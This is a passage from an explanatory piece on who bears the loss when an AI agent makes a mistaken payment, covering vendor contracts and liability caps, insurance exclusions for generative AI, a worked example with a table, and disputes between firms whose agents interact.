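Courts and regulators will usually look to the deployer first. Its contract with the vendor largely determines how much of the loss it can pass on. IMDA advises organisations to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in these contracts, and to reconsider the deployment where gaps remain. It also suggests asking vendors for logs of what the agent did. Without these logs, the deployer may be unable to prove that the software was at fault.

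Vendors commonly limit the damages they will pay, often to the fees the customer paid in the previous year. They may also promise very little about accuracy, in which case an agent can make an expensive mistake without the vendor breaking the contract. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard ones.

Insurance may cover part of the remaining loss, depending on the wording. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. General liability mostly concerns injury and property damage, so a firm that has paid the wrong amount would more likely claim on its professional, cyber or crime policies. A crime policy may cover a payment to a fraudster but not an accidental duplicate payment. By contrast, some insurers at Lloyd's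 of London began offering a policy in 2025, developed with the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected.

Suppose an agent pays out $150,000 by mistake and the firm recovers $60,000 from the suppliers. The contract with the agent's vendor caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, $24,000, and the firm's insurance covers losses above the first $25,000.

| Situation | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Firm loses |
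|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor broke the contract and the policy covers the loss | $24,000 | $41,000 | $25,000 |
| The vendor broke the contract but the policy excludes AI | $24,000 | Nothing | $66,000 |
| The vendor kept to the contract and the policy excludes AI | Nothing | Nothing | $90,000 |

Responsibility is harder to divide when another company's agent is involved. If a supplier's billing agent and a customer's payment agent each respond to the other's mistakes, neither company controls the whole exchange. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures of this kind are beyond any single organisation's controls, and point to rules agreed between the organisations as one remedy. For example, trading partners could agree to return duplicate payments within a fixed time and to keep their agents' logs until that time has passed.
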